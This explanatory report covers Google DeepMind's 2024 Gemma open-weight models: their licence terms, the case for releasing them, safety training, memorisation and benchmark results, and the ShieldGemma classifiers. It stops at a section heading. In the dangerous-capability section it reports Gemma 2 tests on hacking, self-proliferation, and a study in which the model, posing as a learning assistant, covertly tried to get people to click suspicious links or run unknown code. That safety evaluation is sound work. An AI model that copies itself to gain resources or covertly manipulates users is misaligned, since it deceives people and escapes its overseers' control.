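# Google DeepMind's Gemma open-weight models of 2024 and their safety approach

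## What Google released in 2024, and why it kept Gemini closed

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and began releasing a second generation, Gemma 2, in June. Anyone could download the models and run them on their own hardware. Google kept its stronger models, the Gemini family, on its own servers, where outsiders could use them only through Google's products and services.

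An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download. The weights are the numbers, several billion of them in Gemma's case, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Anyone who has them can run the model, study its inner workings, and train it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, often through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

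Google preferred a scale to this two-way split, and described one in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), which it sent in March to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. NTIA (2024) had opened a consultation on open-weight models on 21 February, the day Gemma came out. Google's scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, such as DeepMind's Gopher. Next comes API access, as with Gemini Ultra 1.0, and then release of the weights to vetted researchers, as Meta first did with its OPT models. Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 are at the next level, where anyone may download the weights but the developer holds back some or all of the code and sets licence terms. The scale ends with models such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, which people can use, change and share without restriction.

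Google released each Gemma model in two forms. The pretrained form has learned only to predict the next piece of text and has had no training in refusing requests. The instruction-tuned form has had further training on example answers and on human raters' preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), so that it answers requests helpfully and declines some of them.

### The models

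The February release had two sizes, 2B and 7B, named for their approximate number of weights in billions. Google's launch post, *Gemma*, described them as lightweight models built from the same research and technology as Gemini. The 2B model suited ordinary processors and portable devices, while the 7B model suited a graphics card. According to the technical report, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), Google trained the 2B model on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English web documents, mathematics and code, and the 7B model on 6 trillion. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison gave 2 trillion for the smaller model in *21st February 2024*, which does not match the current report.

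Gemma 1.1 updated the same two sizes with better performance and bug fixes. TechTarget dates its release to 5 April 2024, a few days before Google announced it alongside some specialised variants. Google released Gemma 2 in June in 9B and 27B sizes, and added a new 2B model at the end of July.

| Model | Released (2024) | Total weights | Training tokens | Pretraining method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
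| Gemma 1 2B | February | 2.5 billion | 3 trillion | next-token prediction |
| Gemma 1 7B | February | 8.5 billion | 6 trillion | next-token prediction |
| Gemma 2 2B | July | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | distillation |
| Gemma 2 9B | June | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | distillation |
| Gemma 2 27B | June | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion | next-token prediction |

Distillation means that a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In ordinary pretraining the model sees some text, guesses the next token, and receives a correction toward the single token that came next. In distillation a larger "teacher" model first assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the small "student" learns to match the whole distribution. As the Gemma Team set it out in the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the student minimises

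−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

where c is the text so far, the sum runs over the possible next tokens x, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The student therefore learns from each token which alternatives were plausible as well as which one occurred. In a trial with a 2B model and 500 billion tokens, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The team described the teacher only as a large language model, though elsewhere in *Gemma 2* it wrote of "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". A larger model also wrote most of the example answers for instruction tuning.

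### The terms of use

Google released Gemma under its own licence, the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024). The version of 1 April allowed anyone to use, modify and redistribute the models for free, including commercially. People who passed on a copy or a modified version had to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, supply the terms, and mark any files they had changed. These duties also applied to "model derivatives", which included new models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Google claimed no rights in the text Gemma produced and made users solely responsible for it.

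A separate document, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), lists the restrictions. Users may not use Gemma for crimes, child sexual abuse material, malware, phishing, harassment, deceptive impersonation or pornography. The policy also prohibits unlicensed legal or medical practice and, under the heading of misleading content, automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. Users also may not try to circumvent safety filters or deliberately make the model break the policy. Read literally, that rule covers a researcher who tests whether Gemma's refusals can be bypassed, and the policy makes an exception for scientific work only in the entry on sexual content.

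Google reserved the right to restrict violators' use "remotely or otherwise", and anyone whose licence it terminated had to delete their copies. It is hard to see how Google could enforce this against a copy on a private machine. In its consultation response, Google conceded that developers of open models cannot verify how people end up using them, and that if one hosting platform removes a model, another can still offer it. The terms give Google a legal claim against companies it can identify, but they are much less useful against anonymous users.

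Gemma's original terms of 21 February required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison objected that day, saying that one of the biggest benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. He then found nearly the same sentence in the Stable Diffusion and BigScience Open RAIL-M licences, so Google had not invented it. The clause had some safety logic, since a developer that cannot recall a flawed model can at least ask people to stop using it.

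The clause lasted less than six weeks. The version of 1 April keeps only the statement that Google may update Gemma from time to time. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Google had changed the terms in response to developers' feedback, to give them more flexibility. As of 5 August, Google's *Terms of Use archive* (2024) still listed 1 April as the date of the last change, so the looser terms also applied to Gemma 2. The clause is also absent from Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the models before Gemma 4. Gemma 4 has a different licence.

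The use restrictions explain why Google called Gemma an "open model" and avoided "open source". In its consultation response, Google said that the established definition of open-source software requires a licence to permit redistribution, allow derived works and not restrict use. Gemma's terms do not meet the last requirement. In Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio of the company's open-source office and Helen King of Google DeepMind added that the older concepts do not transfer neatly to AI, where it is unclear what counts as a derived work or whom to credit for it. Google was not entirely consistent, since Mesnard and colleagues used "open-sourcing" when they argued for the release. News coverage also often called Gemma open source.

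### The argument for release

Google first argued that small models able to run on a laptop lower the cost of entry for new companies and independent developers, and that people can adapt them to needs Google has not served. In its consultation response, it gave the example of Navarasa, a version of Gemma that outside developers had tuned for 15 Indian languages within a month of the launch.

Google also argued that safety research needs open models. Researchers often need a model's weights, which an API does not provide, to find out how it represents a concept internally or how an attack gets past its training. Google cited earlier work of this kind, including a method for reducing gender bias in its BERT model and studies of adversarial attacks. Bertucio and King argued that many existing safety measures assume the developer controls access and can filter queries, so someone has to build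 measures for models where the developer can do neither. This seems to be the strongest part of the case because it does not require Gemma to be especially capable, though it leaves open how far findings on a small model apply to a large one.

Google weighed these benefits against several risks. Release is irreversible because people can copy the weights and share them beyond the developer's control. Google could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, whatever the terms of use said. A developer that runs a model behind an API can also filter its inputs and outputs, a defence that Mesnard and colleagues acknowledged Gemma would lack. In the consultation response, Google added that a flaw in an open model can spread into the versions other people build from it, while the owner of a hosted model can find and patch the flaw. Bertucio and King wrote that, for these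 reasons, Google held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse.

The deciding argument for release was that Gemma would add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Mesnard and colleagues wrote that, given the larger systems already accessible, Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". They gave no estimate or threshold for "negligible", and they acknowledged that no established framework existed for evaluating the harms of open models. The reasoning is still sensible within limits, because a weaker model gives little to someone who can already get better help elsewhere.

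The February wording counts any accessible system as "elsewhere", which would include closed models behind an API. But those models come with filters, and their owners can cut off abusive customers, so for someone who wants a model without safeguards, Gemma should be compared with other downloadable models. Some of these, such as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, were larger than Gemma at the time, so the conclusion probably holds for Gemma 1 on this stricter comparison too.

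In *Gemma 2* the team did use the stricter comparison, and again expected a negligible effect, this time because of "the number of larger and more powerful open models". This claim is less clear-cut for the 27B model. The team's own results include ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Gemma 2 27B scored 1218, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B at 1206. Four open models scored higher. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a model called Athene came out in July, after the 27B, and the fourth, a version of DeepSeek-V2 labelled 0628, led by only two points, within the margin of error. By this measure Gemma 2 27B was, at its release, level with or slightly ahead of every open model in the comparison that was already out. But Arena ratings measure which answers people like, which is a poor guide to what a model could help someone do, and Llama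 3 70B was ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 79.2 to 75.2. The team's claim is therefore defensible, but by June Google was releasing one of the strongest open models, which weakened the argument that more powerful ones were already available.

Google had itself warned the NTIA that this kind of reasoning can go wrong. It wrote that some abilities are discovered only after many people have used a model, so developers may release one "under a false premise of limited marginal risk". It also warned that developers who each neglect the cumulative effect of their releases may together raise the risk to society. This second warning applies directly to comparing a new model with those already available, because each release can add negligible risk over the last while the baseline keeps rising. Gemma 2 27B became part of that baseline for later releases. Google also noted that better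 prompting, added tools and cheap fine-tuning can make a model considerably more capable than it was at release. An assessment from 2024 may therefore soon be outdated, while the weights stay in circulation.

When *Gemma 2* came out, the team said it had received no reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence, because Google cannot observe what people do with downloaded copies and relied on its own monitoring and on others to report misuse.

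### Competition and the cloud

Google also had a business reason to release Gemma. Jeanine Banks and Tris Warkentin, the Google executives who wrote the launch post, said that developers were combining open models with APIs, and that Google wanted both kinds of work on its cloud. According to TechTarget, Google offered $300 in credits to first-time Google Cloud customers who used Gemma, and up to $500,000 in credits for research projects. Google can earn money from a free model if people rent its computers to run it, and a customer who starts with Gemma could easily move to paying for Gemini later.

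Google was also late to this market. Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral already had a following among developers. Mesnard and colleagues reported an average of 56.9 across 18 benchmarks for Gemma 7B, against 54.5 for Mistral 7B and 46.9 for Llama 2 7B. (The Llama figures came from Meta's own publication, because Google considered the Llama licence too restrictive to run the tests itself.) Tech Brew (2024) connected the launch with a memo leaked in 2023, in which a senior Google software engineer worried that open-source alternatives such as Llama were "quietly eating our lunch". The Decoder, in *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family*, described Gemma as Google's way into the open-source market. The memo was one engineer's opinion, and Google's public documents don't link the decision to it. It is still reasonable to infer that competition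 played some part, especially since Google compared Gemma with Llama and Mistral models in its benchmarks.

### What Google said about keeping Gemini closed

In its consultation response, the fullest statement of its policy on open weights from that year, Google did not directly explain why it kept Gemini closed. It mentioned Gemini mainly as an example of API access. Google said more generally that developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, "would have to meet a very high safety threshold" before releasing the weights. It based this caution on the rapid advances it expected, and did not claim that existing models were inherently dangerous. It thought there should be a presumption against releasing some future models, such as ones that could speed up the development of hacking tools.

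Google also raised the idea that guidelines "could suggest" a developer first offer its most capable model through an API or a similar controlled channel for an extended period, and consider releasing the weights only if no major safety incident occurred. Keeping Gemini behind an API is consistent with this idea, but Google did not specify how long the period should last or commit to releasing Gemini's weights afterward.

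The same document lists business risks that any company takes when it opens a model. Its intellectual property may leak, it gives up much of its control over misuse, and its reputation may suffer for what others do. In the same passage, Google asked for clearer liability rules, saying responsibility should usually fall on whoever is closest to the end user. That would suit a company that gives models away, though such a company cannot see how people use them.

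Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke more freely about the question in an early 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Demis Hassabis*. He called his company a huge proponent of open science and pointed to its published work, from transformers to its weather model GraphCast. But he thought general-purpose AI was different. He asked how anyone would stop bad actors, "individuals or up to rogue states", from repurposing an open system for harm, and said he had not heard a convincing answer from those who wanted to open everything.

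He went further that August on Google DeepMind's own podcast, in *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024). He thought openness was fine for the models of the time but could become dangerous within two to four years, or once systems acted more independently. He argued that a company can cut off access to a closed model when someone abuses it, whereas releasing weights is "a one-way door". He suggested that open models might trail the frontier by about a year, and the Gemma releases roughly fitted that approach.

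This is the closest thing to a stated rule connecting Google's open release of Gemma with its decision to keep Gemini closed. How far Gemma lagged behind Gemini in practice depends on the measure. On Chatbot Arena, the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1261 and Gemma 2 27B scored 1218, which implies that people would prefer Gemini's answer only about 56 percent of the time. The gap was much larger on hacking exercises.

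Outsiders have inferred a commercial reason for keeping Gemini closed. Google sells access to Gemini, and free weights would let any cloud company sell the same thing. The consultation response comes closest to confirming this in its remark about leaking intellectual property. Since there were both safety and commercial reasons to keep Gemini closed, the decision doesn't show which mattered more to Google.

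In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis again supported open source while asking how to stop bad actors from repurposing it. By July 2026 he had put a timeframe on this concern, telling Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months the capabilities behind current AI-driven cyber risks, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open models that no government controls.

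## How Google trained and tested the models for safety before release

Google built safety into Gemma by filtering the pretraining text, fine-tuning the models on example answers, and then training them further on human preferences. The pretrained models went through only the filtering. Nearly all the pre-release evidence of how well these steps worked comes from Google's own tests.

### Filtering, fine-tuning and RLHF

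*Gemma* reports that Google used simple rules and classifier models to remove harmful or low-quality documents, and some personal and other sensitive information, from the pretraining text. According to Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 1, the company also screened for child sexual abuse material at several stages. Google used the same filters for Gemma 2. It published no figures on how much text the filters removed or how much harmful material they missed.

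Filtering training data can keep some dangerous details out of a model and make it less likely to produce abusive text unprompted, but it cannot teach the model to refuse. If someone gives a pretrained model a harmful request, a harmful answer may be the most likely continuation.

The models learn to refuse requests in the later stages of training. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of prompts and good answers. Software or other models wrote some of these pairs, so the team removed those with unsafe or toxic answers, personal information, or a model misidentifying itself. To choose among mixtures of training data, the team had a test model and a baseline model answer the same prompts, shuffled the answers, and had a larger model choose between them. Some of the prompt sets focused on safety. For Gemma 2, the team added to the training data prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M,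 a public collection of chatbot conversations, but not the chatbots' answers.

RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score exceeds B's, the closer the probability comes to one. The team then trained Gemma to produce answers with high scores. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model without giving better answers, so the team also had a large model compare the results with baselines. Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times the size of the model it trained.

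The instruction-tuned models had to follow the safety policies Google used for Gemini. These prohibit sexual content, hate speech and harassment, dangerous instructions, encouragement of self-harm, harmful disclosure of personal data, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. All the fine-tuning examples and preference data were in English. Gemma's refusals in other languages therefore depend on how well that training carries over, and Google reported no test of this for either generation.

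### Memorised training text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may include personal details. For Gemma 1, the team sampled 10,000 documents from each training corpus and gave the pretrained models the first 50 tokens of each. It counted a passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens the model produced exactly matched the next 50 in the document. It also measured "approximate" memorisation, which allowed an edit distance of 10 percent, to catch copies with small changes.

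Gemma 1 memorised about as much training text as PaLM, an older Google model, according to an estimate across Gemma's whole training set. The team considered this estimate more reliable than an initial comparison in which Gemma appeared to memorise much less than PaLM and PaLM 2. That comparison used text the PaLM models had trained on, and Gemma's training data overlapped little with theirs. Counting near-exact matches as well as exact ones raised the amount of memorised text by roughly 50 percent.

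*Gemma 2* reports that the Gemma 2 models had an exact memorisation rate below 0.1 percent. Even their approximate rate was much lower than Gemma 1's exact rate. Both generations memorised more from code, wiki pages and scientific text than from other sources.

The team also ran the memorised text through a Google Cloud tool that looks for personal data and grades its severity. It found nothing in the most severe category for either generation. Gemma 1 reproduced some text with possible personal data of lower severity, and such text made up 0.00026 percent of what Gemma 2 had memorised. The tool matches patterns without considering context, so it probably overcounts personal data.

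The memorisation test is the best documented of Google's safety tests, since it has a clear method and covers both generations. It is also the only one with results for pretrained models. But its rates are averages over a sample, so a model could still have memorised a particular person's details.

### Human raters and safety benchmarks

Google also asked people to compare Gemma's answers with those of other models. For Gemma 1, it used about 400 prompts designed to test basic safety and compared the answers with those of Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct. The score is the share of comparisons Gemma won plus half the share it tied. Gemma 1.1 7B won 51.5 percent and tied 23.9 percent, for a score of about 63.5 percent. The original February version scored 58 percent.

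For Gemma 2 the rival was GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed flagship at the time.

| Model | Rival | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | Mistral 7B | 42.9% | 30.2% | 26.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | GPT-4o | 37.4% | 10.8% | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o | 53% | 9% | 38% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | 48.2% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 57.8% |
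| Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | 49.6% | 10.8% | 39.6% | 55.0% |

(The published shares for the 9B model add up to only 95.7 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

The improvement over Gemma 1.1 is large. The team concluded that Gemma 2 models of every size gave safer and more appropriate answers than GPT-4o. This is true on average, but raters still preferred GPT-4o's answer to the 27B model's on about four prompts in ten. The scores are also relative, so two models that both answer most prompts safely could get the same score as two that both answer many of them badly. The prompts were single questions, so they did not test whether a user could overcome a refusal by persisting over a long conversation.

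Google measured how often Gemma 2 broke its policies by sending the models a large number of machine-written adversarial prompts and having people judge the answers. The team did not report the violation rate itself, which would have been more useful to outsiders than a win rate. It said only that the rate was "significantly lower overall", especially on child safety.

Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. *Gemma* states that its models outperformed competitors on six standard safety benchmarks, but the accompanying table lists ten, and the only competitor in it is Mistral 7B. For eight of the ten, it is clear whether a higher or lower score is better, and Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral each lead on four of those. Gemma did better on toxicity, scoring 38.75 on Toxigen against Mistral's 61.77, where lower is better. Mistral did better on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and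 on Winogender, which tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. It also led by 97.53 to 86.06 on the part of BBQ that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. Gemma reaches six wins only if it is credited with both remaining benchmarks, BOLD and CrowS-Pairs, which measure bias in ways that are harder to rank.

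On launch day, Google cited the human comparisons as evidence of "state-of-the-art safety performance". Beating one model of similar size is weak support for that claim. Gemma 2's benchmark results were mixed. The 9B model scored 79.17 on Winogender, up from 57.64 for Gemma 1.1 7B, but the new 2B model's toxicity score on Toxigen was 48.32, up from 29.64 for its predecessor.

### Dangerous capabilities of Gemma 2

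Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. Google published results from these tests for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B and two closed models, its December 2023 flagship Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
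| Google's internal hacking challenges | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Participants who felt a personal connection | 69% | 82% | 80% |
| Participants who clicked a suspicious link | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| Participants who ran unknown code | 14% | 17% | 11% |

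In the hacking challenges, the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a piece of secret information. InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the three sets. Google left out challenges that needed internet access, so its scores can't be compared with those reported by other developers. In a separate test of whether the models could spot vulnerable code, Gemma 2 and the Gemini models did little better than chance on most datasets.

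Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and acquires the resources to keep running there. Google tested for this with ten tasks, one of which was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server. It also split the tasks into 45 milestones and tested each one separately. Gemma 2 reached nearly half the milestones but could not complete even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet, from start to finish. The team estimated that an expert would have to supply 12,462 bits of information for Gemma 2 to complete all ten tasks, compared with 13,026 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 11,046 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 2 gives the self-proliferation result as 1 of 10, which apparently refers to the one task where the model reached every milestone when they were tested separately.

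The persuasion studies, which used paid volunteers, found that people liked talking to Gemma 2 but that it was not especially good at deceiving them. In one study, participants chatted with the model as if catching up with an old friend, and 75 percent said they would speak to it again, more than for any of the Gemini models. In another, the model posed as a learning assistant while secretly trying to get people to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address or run obscure code. The team thought people complied partly because they trusted the study setting. Gemma 2 had no significant effect on how much of a £20 bonus people gave to charity. When it argued for a false answer to a factual question, beliefs moved by about 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, while human persuaders moved them by 23 points.

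The team tested Gemma's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons with multiple-choice questions and reported only that this knowledge was "low". Google later explained in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that such questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer them is less likely to be dangerous. But without Gemma's scores or a comparison with other models, outsiders cannot tell how little it knew.

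Gemma 2 beat Ultra, Google's earlier closed flagship, on several of these tests, but it is safer to treat the two as roughly equal at hacking. Gemma 2's lead of six challenges on InterCode-CTF could easily be chance, and Ultra did better on the internal set. Google had still released the weights of a model about as good at hacking as the flagship it had introduced half a year earlier. Gemma 2 trailed Gemini 1.5 Pro by a much larger margin. None of the three models solved a Hack the Box challenge, which suggests that Gemma 2 was still far from able to carry out serious attacks by itself.

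### The "higher bar" and Gemma 1

Google published no comparable results when it released Gemma 1. On launch day, it said that it held Gemma to a "higher bar" than its proprietary models and that its evaluations covered CBRN risks, cybersecurity and autonomous replication, but the technical report gives no figures for any of these. On the model page, Google says only that results on "large-scale harms" were within acceptable thresholds under internal policies, without giving the thresholds. The closest published result appeared months later in *Gemma 2*, which reports that CodeGemma 7B, a version of Gemma 1 specialised for programming, solved 12 of the 76 InterCode-CTF challenges and none of the harder ones.

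Google's closed model, Gemini Ultra, had more outside scrutiny. *Gemini* (2023) reports that independent groups tested it for autonomous replication, CBRN risks and hacking ability, mostly with its safety filters on. The Gemma reports describe no equivalent outside testing. A "higher bar" could still mean that Google required better results from Gemma on the same tests, which would make sense for a model it could not recall. But Google published neither the pass marks nor Gemma 1's results, so nobody outside the company can check this.

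### Retrained models and the Frontier Safety Framework

The Gemma 2 results have a larger gap. Google described tests of its instruction-tuned models, which others can retrain. It did not report testing a version that it had deliberately retrained to cause harm, or testing the pretrained models for dangerous capabilities. If the instruction-tuned model refused some tasks or had little training on them, its scores would understate what a determined user could get from it.

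In May 2024, a month before releasing Gemma 2, Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which set out "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. One was the ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google warned in the framework that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards. It also specified in a note that a model's capabilities include those that result from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning", and by this definition, tests of Gemma 2 as released measured only part of its capabilities.

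Retraining probably would not have made Gemma 2 able to self-replicate, since it could not install a Bitcoin wallet unaided. This is less certain for narrower skills such as hacking, which extra training on the right examples might improve.

There is no public evidence that Google applied the framework to Gemma 2. *Gemma 2* does not mention it, although the tests cover several of the same risks. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework, it aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025 and said the risks were beyond the capabilities of existing models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had implemented the framework for frontier models such as Gemini 2.0. Gemma 2 came out between the two announcements, so Google would not have broken a promise by leaving the model out. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*,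 argued that the 2024 document contained only aims and no commitments.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), lets Google release the weights of a model that reaches a critical level, rather than securing them against theft as it normally would, if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google must still consider the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, and can take into account whether similar models with few safeguards are already public. It can also use lighter checks to decide whether a model behind the frontier needs a full assessment.

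### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google published fewer safety results as the models improved. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) still has a section on memorisation. The new models memorised long passages at a much lower rate than earlier ones, and the team found no personal information in the memorised text. But the report has no results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion. The team again described the models' knowledge of weapons as "low", and said the rate of policy violations was low without giving a number.

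The team said it had deliberately streamlined the tests because a less capable model often needs less testing if Google has thoroughly tested a more capable one. This reasoning works well for raw capabilities, because a weaker Gemma model probably cannot complete a hacking task that a stronger Gemini model fails. It works less well for safeguards, because an open model lacks a closed model's filters and account bans. It also requires Google to have tested the stronger model without those protections. The team reported that Gemma 3 27B performed about as well on general benchmarks as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had solved 62 of the 76 InterCode-CTF challenges.

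The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models", whereas in 2024 Google had claimed a higher bar for open models. The Gemma Team tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which is the right condition for an open model, and reported few policy violations and major improvements over Gemma 3 in every category. The report gives no figures for these claims and no results for memorisation or dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page adds only that the models go through the same infrastructure security protocols as its proprietary models.

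Both reports state that Google followed its Frontier Safety Framework, but neither gives results against the framework's critical capability levels, which Google did publish for Gemini 2.5. Gemma has become much more capable at the kind of work hacking requires. On Terminal Bench Hard, a test of complex tasks on a computer's command line, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 36 percent, compared with 4 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

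## The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit and the ShieldGemma classifiers

Google cannot filter what goes into or comes out of downloaded copies of Gemma, so developers who build applications with them have to do it themselves. To help these developers, Google released the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit alongside Gemma in February 2024. In the toolkit's guidance, Google warns that a model may still produce harmful content after safety training, and strongly recommends adding safety classifiers. Input classifiers mainly catch attempts to manipulate the model, while output classifiers catch harmful answers that its training did not prevent.

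The toolkit only helps developers who choose to use it. A safety classifier is a separate model, and Gemma runs without one, so someone who downloads Gemma to write harassing messages can leave the classifier out. Classifiers can make a responsible company's chatbot safer, but they cannot prevent deliberate misuse by a person who controls the weights.

### What the toolkit contains

Google's launch post, *Gemma*, listed three parts of the toolkit: written guidance, a debugging tool and a method for building safety classifiers from a few examples. The guidance covers topics such as writing a content policy and testing a model against it. The debugging tool, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), estimates how strongly each part of a prompt influenced the output, which can help a developer find the instruction behind a bad answer.

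The classifier method is for developers who need to enforce policies that no ready-made filter covers. They fine-tune Gemma on a small set of labelled examples using LoRA, which trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In Google's tutorial, a classifier trained on ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, reached an F1 score of 0.80 with 200 examples and 0.84 with 800.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

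F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a filter flags 100 messages, of which 80 are harmful, and misses another 80 harmful ones. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is about 0.62. A filter that flags almost nothing gets a low F1 even if every message it flags is harmful.

Google added to the toolkit three times in 2024. In May, *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* (Warkentin, Zhai and Peran, 2024) announced the LLM Comparator, which shows two models' answers to the same prompts side by side. The demonstration compared Gemma 1.1 with Gemma 1.0. Google added the ShieldGemma classifiers in July.

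*Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) describes the October additions, which were meant for any language model, including Gemini. SynthID Text puts a hidden watermark in generated text so that software can later recognise it. People who run their own copy of a model can leave out the watermark, just as they can leave out the classifiers. With the Model Alignment library, a developer criticises a model's answers, and a second model rewrites the developer's prompt to address the criticism. Despite the library's name, this does not train a model. Google also made LIT easier to run on its cloud.

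By September 2025, Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* page grouped this material under application design, alignment, evaluation and safeguards. It also pointed developers to classifiers that Google hosts itself, such as the Perspective API for detecting toxic comments.

### How Google built ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma comes in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes, each fine-tuned from the Gemma 2 model of the same size. The launch post, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), recommended the 2B model for live traffic and the larger ones for work where delay matters less.

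The technical report by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), *ShieldGemma*, defines six types of harm:

- **Sexually explicit information** covers graphic sexual content, with an exception for medical terms and sex education.
- **Hate speech** covers slurs, dehumanising language and calls for discrimination or violence against protected groups.
- **Dangerous content** covers material that could help people harm themselves or others, such as instructions for making explosives or for suicide.
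- **Harassment** covers threats, bullying and abuse aimed at another person.
- **Violence** covers gratuitous or shocking descriptions of injury and death.
- **Obscenity and profanity** covers vulgar language.

The team trained the classifiers on all six but generated data only for the first four, and Google's model card lists only those four. None of the definitions mentions malware, phishing, leaks of personal data or false medical advice, all of which Google's rules for Gemma cover. Developers who want to enforce all of those rules also need other filters.

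Most of the training data came from language models, mainly Gemini. The team first had a model list sensitive topics and possible uses, such as emails, tweets and reports. A model then wrote prompts for particular combinations of topic, use, harm and place. Given chefs, stereotypes, a report, hate speech and the UK, it wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. People had to label the examples later because some prompts, like this one, barely qualify as the harm they were written to show. The process yielded 50,000 prompts and another 50,000 prompts paired with answers.

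The team then added 20,000 examples that were more varied or more difficult. One model suggested improvements to a batch of existing examples, and another wrote new examples based on those suggestions. A further 14,000 came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, bringing the total to about 134,000.

The team cut this to 15,000 examples before paying people to label them. It used Cluster-Margin, an algorithm that selects for uncertainty and variety. Gemma 1 estimated the probability p that each example broke a policy, and the algorithm favoured examples with a small margin |p − 0.5|. It would probably keep an example at 0.52, where the margin is 0.02, and would usually drop one at 0.98, where the margin is 0.48. The team kept a tenth of the high-margin examples in case Gemma 1's confident estimates were wrong. It also grouped similar texts and drew from each group in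 turn, which removed many near-duplicates.

Three people then judged each example, and the majority decided its label. The team used 10,500 examples for training and kept 4,500 for testing.

Content filters can mistake mentions of identity groups for abuse. When the Perspective API first launched, it gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain groups, because words such as "gay" or "muslim" often appear in abusive comments. To counter this in ShieldGemma, Google used a language model to swap identity terms in the training examples for others of the same kind, such as one nationality for another. Each rewritten example kept its original label, and people removed bad rewrites. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the classifiers may still judge a text differently when the identity group changes. Google says the models met its internal guidelines on fairness, but gives no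 figures.

### From a Yes to a decision

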